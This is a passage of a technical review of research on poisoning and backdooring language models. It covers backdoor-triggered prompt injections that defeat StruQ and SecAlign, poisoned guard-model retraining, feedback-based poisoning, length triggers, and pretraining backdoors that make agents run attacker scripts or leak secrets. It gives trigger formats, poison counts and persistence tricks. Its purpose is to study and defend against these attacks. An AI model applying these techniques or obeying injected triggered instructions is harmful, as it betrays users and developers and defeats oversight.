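The attacker needs a developer to train on something the attacker wrote. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, the study just mentioned, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make this happen. (Yulin Chen, the first author, is not the Sizhe Chen of StruQ and SecAlign.) The attacker can assemble a large, mostly clean set of instructions and answers, poison part of it, and upload it to a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers look for training data. Or the attacker can sign up as a labeller when a developer pays outside contributors to write or grade examples.

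*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early study of such attacks, explains why a small contribution can matter. Developers had fine-tuned good assistants on around 10,000 example conversations, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining data, and volunteers could join some annotation projects anonymously. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists crowdsourcing and open-source contributions as the usual sources of instruction data and describes the data as hard to vet.

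Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, describe another way to poison training data, through user feedback. Some chat products ask users to choose between two replies and later train on the choices. An attacker can send a prompt that contains an injection and pick the reply that obeys it. If the product shows only one reply, the attacker can rate it good if it obeys the injection and bad if it doesn't, then regenerate the reply and rate again. Shao and colleagues put their own poisoned examples directly into the training set instead of using this method.

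A less obvious target is the data used to update defences. Some developers screen requests for jailbreaks with a separate classifier, called a guard model, and update it with attacks seen in use. In Rapid Response, a scheme Anthropic has adopted among its safeguards, a language model paraphrases each newly caught jailbreak into several variants, and the guard model trains on them. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, wrote jailbreaks that also carried a prompt injection aimed at the paraphrasing model. The jailbreaks worked, so they passed the developer's check, but the injection made the paraphrasing model write examples of the attacker's choosing, which entered the training set labelled "unsafe".

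In the researchers' copy of the pipeline, each submitted jailbreak became about three training examples, so 18 poisoned submissions made up roughly 1% of a set of 6,000. That was enough to make the guard, Llama Guard 4, reject 98% of harmless questions about professional law. The attack could also make the guard miss harmful requests, even though everything the attacker contributed was labeled "unsafe". The researchers took harmless queries that mentioned Harry Potter, deleted the references, and submitted the rest as unsafe. The guard then learned to treat mentions of Harry Potter as a sign of safety. It missed 87% of harmful requests that began with a sentence full of the series' characters, compared with 6% after clean training.

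These attacks targeted a classifier, not the privilege hierarchy. They matter here because language models also write much of the data for hierarchy training, and a model that writes training data can itself follow an injected instruction. A working hierarchy helps prevent this. When Huang and colleagues used Meta SecAlign as the paraphrasing model, it did not follow their injection, and the false alarm rate on law questions fell from 98% to 0%. However, they used fixed, handwritten injection templates, and they expect adaptive attacks to succeed. They also had a language model inspect each submission before it entered the pipeline, and it missed about 10% of the poisoned ones.

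### Two thousand poisoned examples, then clean hierarchy training

Chen and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the pretrained versions of Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, using 100,000 examples from two public collections, 2% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on about 20,000 clean examples with one of two defences, StruQ or SecAlign. A developer who unknowingly picks up bad data and adds a defence afterwards could plausibly follow the same order.

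A poisoned input joins two ordinary instructions, $s_1$ and $s_2$, with a trigger $t$:

$$s_1 \oplus t \oplus s_2 \oplus t \oplus s_1$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one text follows another. The target reply answers only $s_2$. With the records from the SecAlign example, the input would contain the request for the Python function, the trigger, the question of whether dinosaurs exist, the trigger again, and the request for the function again. The target would be the sentence about dinosaurs. The researchers arbitrarily chose a greeting in brackets as the trigger.

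Both instructions are harmless, and the example has no separate data section, so it doesn't look much like an attack on an assistant. In the test inputs, the user's instruction was in the instruction section, and the attacker's instruction was between two triggers at the end of a document in the data section. The models applied what they had learned to this different layout.

The four injected tasks were to print only a phishing address, write an advertisement for Amazon, answer a simple unrelated question, and reveal a password that the system prompt says to keep secret. In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate (ASR) of the best of five handwritten attacks without the trigger, and the second is the ASR with the trigger.

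| Injected task | Clean training | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing address | StruQ | 25% → 100% | 7% → 96% | 39% → 100% |
| Phishing address | SecAlign | 0.4% → 98% | 0.4% → 98% | 0% → 98% |
| Advertisement | StruQ | 9% → 100% | 18% → 100% | 13% → 100% |
| Advertisement | SecAlign | 2% → 100% | 2% → 50% | 1% → 100% |
| Unrelated question | StruQ | 1% → 93% | 33% → 94% | 1% → 98% |
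| Unrelated question | SecAlign | 0% → 99% | 1% → 98% | 0% → 90% |
| Secret password | StruQ | 18% → 74% | 27% → 89% | 32% → 82% |
| Secret password | SecAlign | 10% → 61% | 56% → 63% | 12% → 59% |

SecAlign is the better defence against ordinary injection in most of these rows, but on the phishing task it gives almost no protection once the trigger appears. The results on unrelated questions suggest that the models had learned to obey any instruction placed between the triggers, rather than particular orders. Defences that only change the prompt, such as adding a warning or repeating the user's instruction, gave no protection, and the phishing attack succeeded every time against all of them.

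The trigger also made the models ignore the user's task. Undefended models answered the user's own question in fewer than 1% of replies to triggered injections, compared with 11% to 21% for the strongest ordinary attack. A victim might notice the missing answer, but a developer running routine benchmarks would notice very little, because scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most half a point.

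Two results in the table, both for SecAlign on Mistral, are weaker than the rest. SecAlign halved the success of triggered advertisements. Chen and colleagues suggest that SecAlign's training examples may resemble advertising requests, or that Mistral is unusual, but they did not test either idea. On the password task, ordinary attacks already succeeded 56% of the time, and the backdoor added only about eight points. SecAlign trains models to ignore instructions in data but does not train them to keep a system prompt secret, which may be why it did badly on this task with or without poisoning.

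### Where the attack runs out

Two thousand poisoned examples is a lot for an attacker to insert, but Chen and colleagues also ran the phishing test on Qwen2-7B with fewer. With 500 examples, or 0.5% of the set, the attack worked about as well as before. With 100 examples, or 0.1%, triggered injections succeeded about 70% of the time on the undefended model but only about 7% of the time on the model defended with StruQ.

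That 7% is no better than an attacker could do without a backdoor, since the five ordinary attacks on the StruQ version of Qwen2-7B succeeded 8% to 25% of the time in the main experiment. So for this model, task and defence, the backdoor stops giving the attacker an advantage somewhere between 500 and 100 poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues did not report results at the lower poisoning rates for SecAlign or for the other two models. The number of poisoned examples and their share of the data also fell together, so the test can't show which of the two matters.

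### Filtering the data and repairing the model

A standard filter for removing poisoned examples before training fails here. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, because an inserted trigger is expected to make text look odd. But each poisoned input ends by repeating its first instruction, and repeated text is easy to predict. Measured with Llama3-8B, the average perplexity was 1.93 for poisoned inputs and 2.96 for clean ones, so a filter that discards the most surprising examples would discard clean ones first. Another filter flags words whose removal makes a text much less surprising, but removing the trigger lowered the average only from 1.93 to 1.90.

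These two filters fail, but the poisoned examples may still be easy to find. Few honest users repeat an instruction with a different one in between, so a search for that pattern would probably catch most of the poisoned examples. The attacker could then reword the second copy, and the filter would need another revision.

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the trained models with fine-mixing, which replaces many of a model's weights with those of the clean pretrained version and then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. This removed the phishing attack completely on Llama3-8B, but the attack still succeeded 37% of the time on Mistral and 71% on Qwen. Triggered advertisements still succeeded more than 90% of the time on Mistral and Qwen and 50% of the time on Llama3-8B, so a defender who tested Llama3-8B only for phishing would have wrongly concluded that it was clean.

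### Why clean training can leave the backdoor in place

The attacker wants the finished model $M$ to behave as follows, where $x$ is the whole input:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reply to the injected instruction} & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ \text{reply to the user's instruction} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In hierarchy training, the correct reply always follows the user's instructions. If none of the training examples contains the trigger, a backdoored model that computes $M$ answers them all correctly. Its loss is as low as that of a model with no backdoor, so minimizing the loss does not favor either model.

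A backdoor can survive for this reason, but it won't necessarily, because training a model to resist ordinary injections changes weights that also affect its response to triggered ones. That side effect was evidently large enough to remove nearly all of the backdoor with 100 poisoned examples, but not with 500.

Newer ways of building hierarchy-training data leave the same gap. *SecOPD* (2026) draws each injection from a pool and usually inserts it at the start or end of the data. This would help only if the pool contained the attacker's phrase. *SecPO* (2026) uses a more intensive search, in which an attacker model makes 240 attempts per training example to beat the current version of the model, while a judge scores its progress from 1 to 10. Because this search builds on attempts that partly work, it may miss a secret phrase that has no effect until most of it is present.

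The same kind of gap exists without poisoning. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports tests of injections that take effect only after a later, harmless message from the user. Against Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-weight model, immediate injections succeeded in none of about 2,000 test episodes, while delayed ones succeeded in 11.8%. The model's training examples each had a single turn, so none contained a delayed attack. Because those injections were visible, a defender can add them to the next round of training, which isn't possible with a phrase that only the attacker knows.

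### Is a delimiter just an official trigger?

Poisoned training examples may be a threat to any learned hierarchy. A reserved delimiter and a backdoor trigger are both patterns that control whose instructions the model follows, and the model learns both from training examples. If it learns them in the same way, the delimiter has no built-in advantage over the trigger.

StruQ and the poisoned fine-tuning use the same supervised loss and differ only in the choice of reply. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the recipe for backdoors to build access control, which is direct evidence that the recipe can produce a legitimate privilege marker. They mixed 200 ordinary examples with 200 in which the system prompt contained a special string, and trained models to give a privileged type of medical reply only when the string was present. Three of four open models gave that reply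 every time with the string and never without it. The fourth, Gemma-2-9B, gave it 82% of the time with the string. On Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 10 to 20 examples with the string were enough.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues can be read as a test of which of the two kinds of pattern has more influence on the model. The data delimiter marks the attacker's text as having no authority, while the trigger marks it as an order. The model usually follows the trigger, even though the delimiter appears in all 20,000 examples of the later training and the trigger in only 2,000 examples of the earlier one.

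The argument is less convincing about what happens inside the network, because none of these studies compared delimiters and triggers there. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared triggers with one another in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They planted several backdoors for jailbreaking a model and measured the average change each trigger made to the network's internal activity. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind changed this activity in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means identical directions). For some pairs of different kinds, such as an odd word and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. Applying the same measurement to a role marker and a trigger would be a fair test of the argument.

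The one clear difference between reserved delimiters and an attacker's trigger is that software outside the model can filter out the delimiters. StruQ's front end can delete them from untrusted text because the developer knows what they are, but an attacker's trigger passes through like ordinary text. The special string in *Backdoor4Good* falls between the two. The model's owner controls it and users cannot see it, but anyone who learns it can type it unless software also strips it from user messages.

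### Poison without a secret phrase

PoisonedAlign, a method from Shao and colleagues, makes a model more likely to follow injections in general, without relying on a fixed trigger. To build a poisoned preference example, they join two ordinary prompts with a separator of the kind that injection attacks use, such as a fake answer followed by an instruction to ignore what came before. The preferred reply answers the second prompt and the rejected reply answers the first. This is in effect a SecAlign record with the two replies swapped.

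They added 100 such examples to 1,000 ordinary preference examples (10% poison) and trained four open models with DPO, the loss that SecAlign uses. They tested the models on 49 pairings of seven language tasks, with one task from the user and one from the attacker. Their strict score counts an attack as successful only if the model does the attacker's task correctly and does not do the user's.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strict score rose from 0.37 after clean training to 0.70 after poisoned training. A looser score, which counts an attack as successful even if the model also did the user's task, rose only from 0.56 to 0.71. The clean model was therefore already carrying out the attacker's task more than half the time, and much of the rise in the strict score came from the poisoned model no longer doing the user's task as well. With the same data, the strict score rose by 0.26 on Gemma-7b-it,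 but by only 0.08 on Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.06 on Falcon-7b-instruct. Shao and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions better are easier to poison in this way.

Wrong labels alone did not have this effect. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in ordinary examples, with no injected prompt, moved the strict score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 0.01. A poisoned example has to include an injected prompt and reward the model for obeying it.

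The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, through Microsoft's Azure service. Its strict score rose from 0.40 to 0.60 with one dataset and from 0.52 to 0.69 with another. OpenAI had reportedly trained the model on the instruction hierarchy, so the poisoned examples came after the hierarchy training and weakened what was left of it. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the poisoned examples came before the hierarchy training.

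Shao and colleagues did not test PoisonedAlign against StruQ or SecAlign. Clean hierarchy training would probably undo more of this damage than it would of a backdoor, because its examples have the same form as the poisoned ones and teach the opposite. A model that now follows injected instructions in general makes mistakes on those examples, and the training corrects them, whereas a model with a secret trigger makes no extra mistakes to correct. An experiment to check this prediction would take little compute.

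The researchers tested two detectors designed for backdoors. One, BEAT, attaches each text to a harmful request the model should refuse, and raises an alarm if the refusal disappears. The researchers set it to give false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. On the model poisoned with preference data, it caught at least 98% of injections that used the same separator as the poison, but only 12% to 16% of those with no separator. On a model poisoned through supervised fine-tuning, it never caught more than 25% of injections. It also caught 68% to 81% of injections with the full separator on the original, unpoisoned Llama, so it seems to respond to the separator more than to the poisoning.

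BAIT scans a whole model for a particular output that the model produces suspiciously easily, but PoisonedAlign has no fixed output for it to find. BAIT gave the clean preference-trained model a score of 0.9802 and the poisoned one 0.9798. Both scores exceed the alarm threshold of 0.90, so BAIT flags both models and can't tell them apart.

### A trigger with no words in it

Most backdoor filters look for suspicious text, but *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A transformer, the usual design for language models, needs information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Input length therefore affects the network's calculations, and the network can learn to react to it. In tests on small open models, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91% on a text-classification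 task.

Another of their tests used poisoned examples to teach a model to answer any sufficiently long query by printing its system prompt. The model revealed even system prompts it had never seen in training. With the threshold set at 64 tokens, it did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67. In a further test, the backdoor still worked after later fine-tuning on an unrelated task, though its attack success rate fell to about 40%.

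In the other test, a model learned to call an email tool and send off the conversation once it was long enough. This happened in 1% of trials under 500 tokens and in 75% of trials over 700, although only 32 trials were that long. The user unknowingly triggers this backdoor by continuing to talk, and the attacker doesn't need to send anything.

Defences that look for odd words do little against this attack. ONION, which deletes surprising words, left an ASR of 90.5% at its most aggressive setting, and even that small reduction came from making the inputs shorter. BAIT found nothing. STRIP, which mixes random text into an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant, worked only when the added text happened to push the input past the attacker's length threshold. Wen and colleagues think a defender who considers length could detect the attack by comparing the model's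 behaviour on similar inputs of different lengths.

The poisoned models did not go through hierarchy training. Such training should weaken a length trigger more than a secret phrase, since any long clean example meets the attacker's condition and carries the right answer. When 100 such examples were mixed into the poisoned training data, the attack success rate was still 95% for a trigger that fires above a certain length, and it fell to 78% for one that requires an exact length. Full hierarchy training uses thousands of examples, but how many are long enough would depend on the threshold the attacker chose.

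### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Iwahana and colleagues used the similarity they found between triggers to develop an effective defence. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanisms, removing the known one should also damage the unknown one.

A test of this defence on jailbreak backdoors used 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rates for three types of unknown trigger fell from 78–93% to 1–7%, with no loss of answer quality. Attack success rates were similar on a Qwen and a Mistral model, though the Mistral model's answer quality dropped somewhat when the defence was applied after training.

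Older methods did much worse on the same Llama model. CROW, which trains for consistency between the network's layers, left attack success rates of 76% to 91%. BEEAR left one backdoor's rate at 59%. It cut another's to 8%, but the model's quality score dropped from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor is meant to make the model do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor for jailbreaking. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the method against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor with a different internal effect.

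For the privilege hierarchy, the first limitation may be less serious than usual, because the defender can guess that the backdoor is meant to make the model obey text in the data section. A developer could plant a dummy backdoor that does the same and then train it away, perhaps as part of SecAlign. Iwahana and colleagues worked on jailbreaks, insults and mathematics, so we don't yet know whether their method removes a backdoor for prompt injection.

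### Poison in the hierarchy-training data itself

None of these experiments poisoned the hierarchy training data. Chen and colleagues poisoned the preceding training stage and kept the StruQ and SecAlign examples clean. PoisonedAlign comes closest in form, but it added its examples to general preference data. *Rapid Poison* attacked the training data of a guard classifier, which is a different kind of defence.

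An attacker who could edit finished SecAlign records could add a trigger to the injected text and swap the preferred and rejected replies. This would teach the backdoor in the same format the model receives in use, and no later hierarchy training would follow to weaken it. The 500 examples that sufficed in the earlier stage would be 2.5% of the clean set's roughly 20,000 records. OpenAI's reinforcement learning tasks have no target replies to swap, so the attacker would have to tamper with the programs that score the replies.

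The outcome is harder to predict if the attacker poisons only a public collection and the developer then builds both the fine-tuning set and the SecAlign set from it. SecAlign creates injections by pasting instructions from some records into others, so some of the injections would be poisoned and contain the trigger. At 2% poison, a set of 20,000 would contain around 400 examples that teach the model to ignore the trigger in the data section, which is where the attacker needs it to work. Other poisoned records would serve as the trusted instruction and reinforce the trigger there. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using clean data for the second stage, so their 98% may overstate how well the backdoor would survive when a developer takes both sets from one source.

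## How much poison is needed, and does it survive later training?

About 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, whether the model has 600 million weights or 13 billion. Whether the backdoor survives post-training depends on what it makes the model do and on what the later training teaches. In published tests, the effect of later training has ranged from removing a backdoor almost completely to leaving it untouched. Nobody appears to have tested whether a pretraining backdoor survives hierarchy training.

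### A count, not a percentage

Chen and colleagues' test couldn't show whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. The distinction matters greatly in pretraining because the datasets are so large. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the text, the share earlier researchers used, attacking a model like Olmo 3 would take 5.9 billion poisoned tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each size received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double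 that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern produces gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

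The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The attack worked about equally well even though the shares differed by a factor of more than 20.

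A second experiment used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The researchers resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. But putting many of them in the same training batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the trigger.

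The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the results, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

When $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, $0.86^{\beta}$ has to shrink to three fifths of its value to keep the ASR the same, which takes fewer than four extra poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data as well, so the exact number means little, but the attacker clearly needed almost no extra poisoned examples when the clean data grew a hundredfold. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, behaved similarly. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough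 to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

A likely reason is that the clean examples don't contain the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. If the same holds for prompt injection, a developer who makes a fine-tuning set ten times larger shouldn't expect the poisoned examples already in it to become harmless.

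### Why gibberish and German

None of these pretraining backdoors made a model obey untrusted text. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching largely because they could measure both during pretraining. A base model will continue a harmful request with or without a trigger, so a jailbreak backdoor becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. Similarly, a backdoor against the privilege hierarchy can't be measured until the model has learned the hierarchy, since a base model has no ranking of sources to violate.

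The behaviours are also much simpler than obeying an injected order, which requires a model to find the order, carry it out and drop what the user asked for. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison, so 250 documents is the amount needed to implant a simple behaviour in a base model, not an estimate of the amount needed to break a hierarchy.

Getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can use public discussion interfaces to place text on other people's web pages. Developers discard much of what they crawl, so an attacker would have to plant more than 250 documents. The paper also introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating whether planted text gets through crawling and filtering.

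### The first attacks to go through post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives in the finished chatbot (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The poisoned documents were imitation conversations in the chat formats of five other models, typed as plain text. The attacker could not write the reserved tokens that the real template used, but three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect on the finished models. One trigger made the model produce gibberish up to 100% of the time, and another made it repeat its prompt. The third attack needed no trigger and shifted the model's opinions, for example about which brand of printer is better. So an attacker who controls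 only web text can affect real conversations without using the developer's role markers.

The fourth attack, a jailbreak trigger, failed. Replies to triggered requests often degenerated into nonsense, but they were not consistently less safe than a clean model's. Safety training opposes jailbreaking more directly than it opposes the other three behaviours. The prompt-repeating attack comes closest to breaching the hierarchy, because it could expose a confidential system message, and it worked better on larger models.

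The gibberish attack still survived later training when the poison was only 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens. But these models saw about 5% of the text in a full training run, and Zhang and colleagues thought a more capable model might have learned the jailbreak properly.

### A backdoor in an agent, stage by stage

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in a longer training pipeline. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time.

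The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation inside a block of context, such as a log or a ticket, attached to a harmless task. This resembles prompt injection because text with no authority sets off the action. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path can appear in the user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything at run time.

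They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in imitation conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had done. Others stated it as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a software change note saying that a certain path now calls for the attacker's command. In the model with 4 billion weights, attacks using the file path succeeded 92.7% of the time after training on documents that stated the behaviour, compared with 3.2% after training on demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

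Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a pattern of response fairly easily but does not correct false information the model has learned about what a situation requires. The results fit this explanation, although the experiment did not look inside the models. This would make filtering harder, because a false sentence in a technical note is much more difficult to find in pretraining data than imitation chat transcripts are.

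The backdoor changed little after supervised fine-tuning. With stated rules and the file path, the 4-billion-weight model's attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The rates were low before supervised fine-tuning because the base model had not yet learned the chat template. The clean fine-tuning made the backdoor usable by teaching the model to act as an agent.

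These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so they are not comparable with the single-attempt rates in most other studies. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt and 10.5% to about 0.35%. Even at 8%, an agent that meets the trigger many times a day could do a lot of damage.

Bigger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the final rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

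This experiment also shows a limit of the 250-document result. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about half a million documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained almost as many tokens and reliably caused gibberish, but the behaviour here was more complicated and was measured after post-training.

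### Training that opposes the planted behaviour

Clean training removes some backdoors slowly and others within a few hundred examples. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, each tenfold increase in that training weakened the German trigger by about the same amount. The model also stopped reacting to strings that resembled the trigger, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident.

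The same researchers then fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. On Pythia, 2,000 of these examples reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 were enough to bring it below 30%. These examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, whereas the clean pretraining text was not specifically related to it.

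Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a jailbreak trigger, an ordinary English sentence, during supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training on harmlessness data then brought the success rate close to zero, both with DPO and with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the replies.

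Sanderson and colleagues argue that the clean training had only deactivated the backdoor, based on experiments in which they also poisoned the preference data. On the smallest Qwen model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate after DPO, while poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. That gap is small, and because the percentages refer to two different datasets, the two attacks may not have used the same number of poisoned examples.

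The case is stronger for PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, and the poisoned fine-tuning data had almost none after clean PPO, but together they brought the backdoor back in the larger models. A developer who tested each dataset separately would have missed the problem. A round of clean DPO before the poisoned PPO was a partial remedy. It suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor enough that the poisoned reward model could no longer bring it back.

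### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

Reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks whether the model succeeded seems much less likely to remove a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents built on someone else's model. The attacker supplies weights with a backdoor that makes the agent upload a file of secrets when a certain comment appears in code. The developer then trains the model on clean coding tasks.

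The backdoor worked every time immediately after insertion. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

An earlier version of the data split, in which some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's, gave much higher figures. Fine-tuning left 40% on the 7-billion-weight model and 49% on the 3-billion-weight one, and reinforcement learning raised these to 44% and 55%. The newer split keeps all tasks separate, so it is the better guide to an attacker who cannot see the developer's data, though Zhan and colleagues note that some overlap may occur in practice.

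There is better evidence that reinforcement learning preserves the remaining effect of the poison than that it strengthens that effect. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a change from 7% to 8% is one case. When the trigger came as early as possible in the conversation, the rate rose from 6% to 12% for the 30-billion-weight model but stayed at 2% for the 7-billion-weight one.

The upload behavior may also have persisted simply because the reinforcement learning did little to remove it. The reinforcement learning used a learning rate 100 times smaller than the fine-tuning and ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000, so it probably moved the weights much less. Its tasks were also clean, so the model had little occasion to attempt the upload and lose reward for it.

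*Kerkoporta* (2026), another study of coding agents, reports the same persistence for a stronger backdoor. On Qwen3.5-4B, the attack success rate was 94.8% after poisoned fine-tuning and 96.2% after twelve further steps of reinforcement learning. On Qwen3.5-9B, it went from 84.1% to 83.8% after twenty-two steps. Planting the backdoor had made both models worse at ordinary tasks, but reinforcement learning restored their performance and so removed a warning sign of the attack.

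An attacker can also use the scoring itself to plant a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues consider reinforcement learning with automatic checks essentially safe from poisoned preferences, because it uses no human labels. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) poisons the training prompts instead. When the trigger is present, the model can pass the check only by also producing harmful content, so even an untampered checking program rewards the backdoor.

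### How a clean update can erase a trigger it never sees

Zhan and colleagues offer a simple account of why clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor at all. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor's loss, which is small when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's action. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be the gradient of that loss and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and to a first approximation:

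$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the clean step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If the gradients are unrelated, the dot product is near zero and the step barely changes the backdoor. A backdoor's survival therefore depends on how strong it was initially and how much clean training happens to raise its loss.

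The tests of both factors used variants of the same model and the older, overlapping data. With the second factor held roughly constant, the weakest variants kept an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%.

An attacker can exploit this with PersistBD, the researchers' method, which trains the backdoored model a little further before release to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of ordinary coding data. With PersistBD, the attack success rate on the 7-billion-weight model in the newer data split was 74% after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, instead of 20%. The method requires control of the weights, so someone who only plants web pages could not use it directly.

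More clean training helps the defender, especially on new data. Repeating the same clean data for another 3,100 updates lowered the 7-billion-weight model's rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 more updates only lowered it to 16%. Switching to about 4,900 unused examples cut it to 2%. The new examples were also failed attempts instead of successful ones, and the model trained on them for longer, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

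Backdoors inserted this way can be easy to notice. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before insertion and 20 afterwards. A developer who knew the original score would have noticed the drop.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where training on clean data creates a backdoor. In all of the experiments described so far, clean data either weakened an existing backdoor or left it unchanged.

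Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples, none containing German words. A second copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German for 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

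(It is odd that lists of numbers can transmit a language at all. The effect, called subliminal learning, occurs when the two models start from the same weights.)

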